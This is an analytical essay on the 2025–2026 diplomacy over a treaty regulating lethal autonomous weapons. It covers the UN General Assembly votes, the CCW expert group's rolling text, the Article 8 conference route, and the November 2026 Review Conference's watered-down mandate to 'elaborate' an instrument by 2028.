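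The United Kingdom spoke for 15 states, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. They welcomed the resolution's call on the expert group to complete its work, but insisted that any future negotiations take place inside the CCW, with the outcome left open. Of the 15, only Poland and Turkey abstained in the full Assembly, and none voted against the resolution. Some of the 164 votes in favour could therefore have come from governments that firmly opposed negotiating outside the CCW.

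The sponsors replied that the two forums complement each other, and the resolutions support this. The Assembly praised the expert group in 2023 and gave its chair a place in the New York programme. In 2025 it asked the parties to the CCW to finish the group's text and left the drafting to them. Israel still voted against, because it thought the wording insinuated that the group's work would lead to talks on a legal framework. Russia accused the sponsors of trying to revise the group's mandate. Both objections concern what the talks should lead to, so the choice of forum would not settle them.

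There is little sign that the Assembly's involvement had damaged the expert group by then. China welcomed the group's "positive progress" since the previous year, the British-led states said they were pleased with its progress, and Israel spoke of great progress. These statements all covered a period that included the New York consultations. They do not prove that the consultations helped, but they weaken the claim that talks in a second forum were bound to do harm.

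The coalition argued that states should negotiate in a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". The British-led group addressed access by inviting countries outside the CCW to join the convention or attend the expert group as observers. It had no answer on blocking, since each new party would gain the same power to block.

### The 2026 resolution and the missed deadline

Guterres had set 2026 as the year for a treaty. That August, a week before the expert group's last session under its mandate, he and Spoljaric renewed their joint appeal. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

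By then the coalition was concentrating on the CCW Review Conference in November, and much of the pressure it had built up outside the CCW was now directed at the CCW itself. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text.

The First Committee approved a fourth resolution on 29 October 2026. It received 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), seven more than the committee's total in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023. Three weeks later, states agreed in Geneva to hold talks that aim to regulate the weapons by 2028 (Reuters in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). Guterres's target of a treaty by 2026 could no longer be met.

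## Did the wider campaign lead to treaty negotiations?

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without starting treaty negotiations. States had come closer to negotiating than in 2021, because the expert group had produced a draft and a majority of the parties had said they were ready to use it.

### The rolling text

The draft grew out of a 2023 mandate in which the parties to the CCW told the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore discuss what a treaty might contain without any government conceding that there would be one. According to Reaching Critical Will, campaigners could not follow the talks on this mandate, and the group was to meet for ten days a year and finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

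The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a text in 2024 and kept revising it between sessions, so delegates called it the rolling text. He also explained his changes to states outside the CCW and to campaigners, including at an online meeting that Acheson (2026) describes in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that the text was unfinished but already a "sufficient basis for negotiations". The states were ready to begin these negotiations "within the CCW". In Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), Elizabeth Minor noted that these supporters included both states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and countries that such weapons could harm most. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them that November, bringing the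 total to 46.

Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring project, keeps the running count. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) adds 26 states in March 2026, when the African parties to the CCW made a group statement, and four more at the GGE's last session, which began on 31 August. That brought the total to 76 states, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128).

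Some of the 76 had not explicitly said they wanted a binding treaty, and some were counted based on a group statement. Opinion was more divided among the states that spoke most. Of the 26 that made at least five statements in March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group removed references to the design and development of weapons, so negotiators who want to place duties on weapons makers have less to build on. It also narrowed the legal standard from all international law to international humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law.

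Two other cuts affected the coalition's main demands. One removed the reference to ethical considerations, although the case against systems that target people rests largely on ethics. The other removed predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, terms for how well people can foresee what a system will do and work out afterwards why it did it. The coalition had treated predictability as part of meaningful human control since 2020.

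The report still describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch considered this enough to start negotiations. However, the 76 states had endorsed earlier, fuller versions, so not all of them would necessarily accept the shorter one as a starting point.

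### The coalition's position on the forum

Shortly before the group's last session, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called for the Review Conference to agree a mandate to negotiate a CCW protocol within one year. It also told states that the exact route or forum was "less important than starting the process itself". Minor had made much the same point in November 2025, when the CCW's annual meeting shrank to half an hour of administrative decisions after the parties struggled to find a chair.

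This was a milder position than in December 2021, when the coalition wrote that an external process looked like the only way forward. Many of the governments that endorsed the rolling text wanted to negotiate in the CCW, and the coalition could now work with them there without promising to stay if the talks failed. But a government could agree that the forum was secondary and still do nothing once Russia objected, so the coalition named a fallback that can begin without consensus.

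### How a conference under Article 8 would work

The fallback is in Article 8 of the CCW, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980). Any party may propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General sends the proposal to all the parties and asks whether they want a conference. If a majority agree, he must convene one promptly. The coalition puts the threshold at 65 parties.

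All states, including those outside the CCW, may take full part in such a conference. States outside the CCW could only observe a conference to amend the convention or an existing protocol. This route under Article 8 would therefore avoid two problems the coalition has complained about in the CCW: its limited membership and one state's power to block the start of negotiations.

It is unclear whether a conference under Article 8 of the CCW would avoid a veto at the end of negotiations. The conference may agree on new protocols, but these "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted in 1980 without a vote. An opponent of a draft protocol could argue that it therefore needs consensus too, and then block it after months of negotiation. The coalition's briefing did not discuss this problem.

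There is a good legal case that the CCW's parties could drop the consensus rule. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, explains that the rule began in 1980, when delegates did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote. In 1995 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised that later conferences were free to choose another procedure. Rosert, a peace researcher in Hamburg, thinks a majority of the parties could make that choice, and she recommends a two-thirds vote for substantive decisions. Even so, the parties have worked by consensus for decades, and a conference under Article 8 would probably begin with a dispute over its own rules.

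A protocol adopted in this way would enter into force six months after twenty states had accepted it, and would bind only the states that accepted it. Russia or the United States could stay out of it, as they can with any other CCW protocol.

In September 2026, 70 parties supported negotiations and the threshold was 65, so the coalition's fallback looked numerically feasible, though losing six parties would have left it one short. Those governments had also endorsed a different approach. In an updated statement that month, Brazil and 46 other countries again asked for negotiations "within the CCW" and said they were working towards a "consensus outcome". Article 8 is part of the CCW, but using it after a failed Review Conference would mean outvoting the objectors rather than seeking consensus. A government that wanted the United States or Russia in the treaty might well refuse to do that.

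Some parties that have not endorsed the rolling text might also agree to a conference. The coalition counted 130 states that supported a binding instrument, though not all of them belong to the CCW. Only a formal proposal would show how many parties were willing to agree to a conference.

### Three timetables for the Review Conference

Governments had competing plans for November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the responsible committee, instead suggested 15 days of negotiations in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) expected the United States and Russia to oppose this fiercely, as both had just voted against the General Assembly's call for the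 CCW to "advance to negotiations".

At the conference, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to an NPR report cited in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The coalition wanted one year, and had called any mandate without a specified outcome, or one aimed at less than a protocol, "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

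### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over procedure. According to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Russia blocked the agenda because of the European Union's speaking rights (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Russia had used a similar tactic against the expert group in March 2022. The parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and talked informally all week to get around the objection.

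Support for a treaty was still broad. At the midpoint of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, put the number supporting binding rules at around 100. On the Wednesday, the Red Cross warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

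*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group disappointed by the outcome, but he quotes the successive drafts, and other reports agree with him on the result. A clear majority had initially backed a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

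On Friday night, the supporters of a treaty made a series of concessions. They accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation is said to have lacked instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the draft no longer contained either phrase.

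The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law, with the expert group to report in 2028. They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. Five years earlier, in 2021, they had told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The consensus rule remained, and the main gain in the wording was the change from "possible measures" to "an instrument".

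Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had, like Russia, resisted binding rules, as Stanciuc reports. France proposed a "hybrid document", and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. A Brazilian diplomat said that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Even if Russia had accepted the word "negotiate", states would still have had to decide whether they were negotiating a treaty.

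### Progress or delay?

Nicole van Rooijen, the coalition's director, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The coalition described the result as a "watered-down mandate". The mandate did not specify a binding outcome, so by the standard the coalition had set in October, it could also have said that states should have rejected the text.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the decision "an empty agreement", and Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue legal rules elsewhere. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

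The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. A diplomat who had been in the talks told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". The mandate does not exclude a binding protocol, and its two years are much shorter than the five that the United States had proposed. But any party can still refuse a protocol in 2028, just as it could in 2026, so agreement on one depends on Russia and the United States changing their minds.

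### A treaty without the major military powers

The calls to negotiate outside the CCW revived the older objection that a treaty would not bind the main military powers if they stayed out. Besides Russia and the United States, the absentees could include Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom, all of which reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva. Human Rights Watch notes that two-thirds of the countries that had made or used cluster munitions took part in Norway's process to ban them. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons might struggle to match that share.

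Human Rights Watch has argued since 2022 that negotiations can also benefit when some states do not take part. When the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks on a nuclear ban, the remaining 124 states could agree on a much stronger text. However, none of the nuclear-armed states has joined that treaty, so it is better evidence that a majority can write strict rules than that those rules change the behavior of the absent states.

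Human Rights Watch expects a strong treaty to stigmatise autonomous weapons, even among states that never sign, but that stigma may be harder to create than it was for landmines. Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions brought governments to the table partly by documenting the harm to civilians. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few places, but armies have not yet deployed them widely, according to the Associated Press. Governments will also be less willing to give up a weapon they think they may need to win, and armed forces expect a great deal from drones in general. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called them the "biggest battlefield innovation in a generation".

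The landmine treaty also shows that members can leave when they feel threatened. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced their withdrawal, citing the danger from Russia. Most members have stayed, but a treaty without the major powers is hardest to keep for states like these five, which are close to a hostile neighbour that never joined.

Some governments worry that a separate process would neglect security. Human Rights Watch answers that supporters of a treaty also have security concerns, such as an arms race and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. It adds that a treaty could regulate development and production, whereas humanitarian law mainly governs use. This is a good reason to want a treaty, but a weaker reason to want one without the leading developers, because they could continue an arms race among themselves.

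Rosert has a different reason for keeping the subject in the CCW. She argues that governments that oppose a rule gradually adjust when they keep hearing the case for it, and that this effect would fade if the supporters met by themselves. After more than a decade of talks, there is little sign of such an adjustment in Russia, and the United States has become more hostile since 2024. Rosert did not want to wait for opponents to change their positions, so she proposed majority voting inside the CCW. In 2026 the parties could not formally adopt their rules of procedure, let alone change them to allow this.

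The case for going ahead is stronger if early rules can shape weapons that most armies do not yet have. Supporters would still need a government willing to host a conference, collect 65 replies under Article 8 or seek a negotiating mandate from the General Assembly. In an article published on 24 November, Rauf told Deen that the most committed states were increasingly prepared to act outside the CCW if it remained blocked. He thought a separate process like Norway's would depend on what the 2027–2028 talks produced and whether the majority was willing to act. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait. In 2022 some of them feared that opening a second track would look like bad faith, and they have now agreed to two more years in Geneva.
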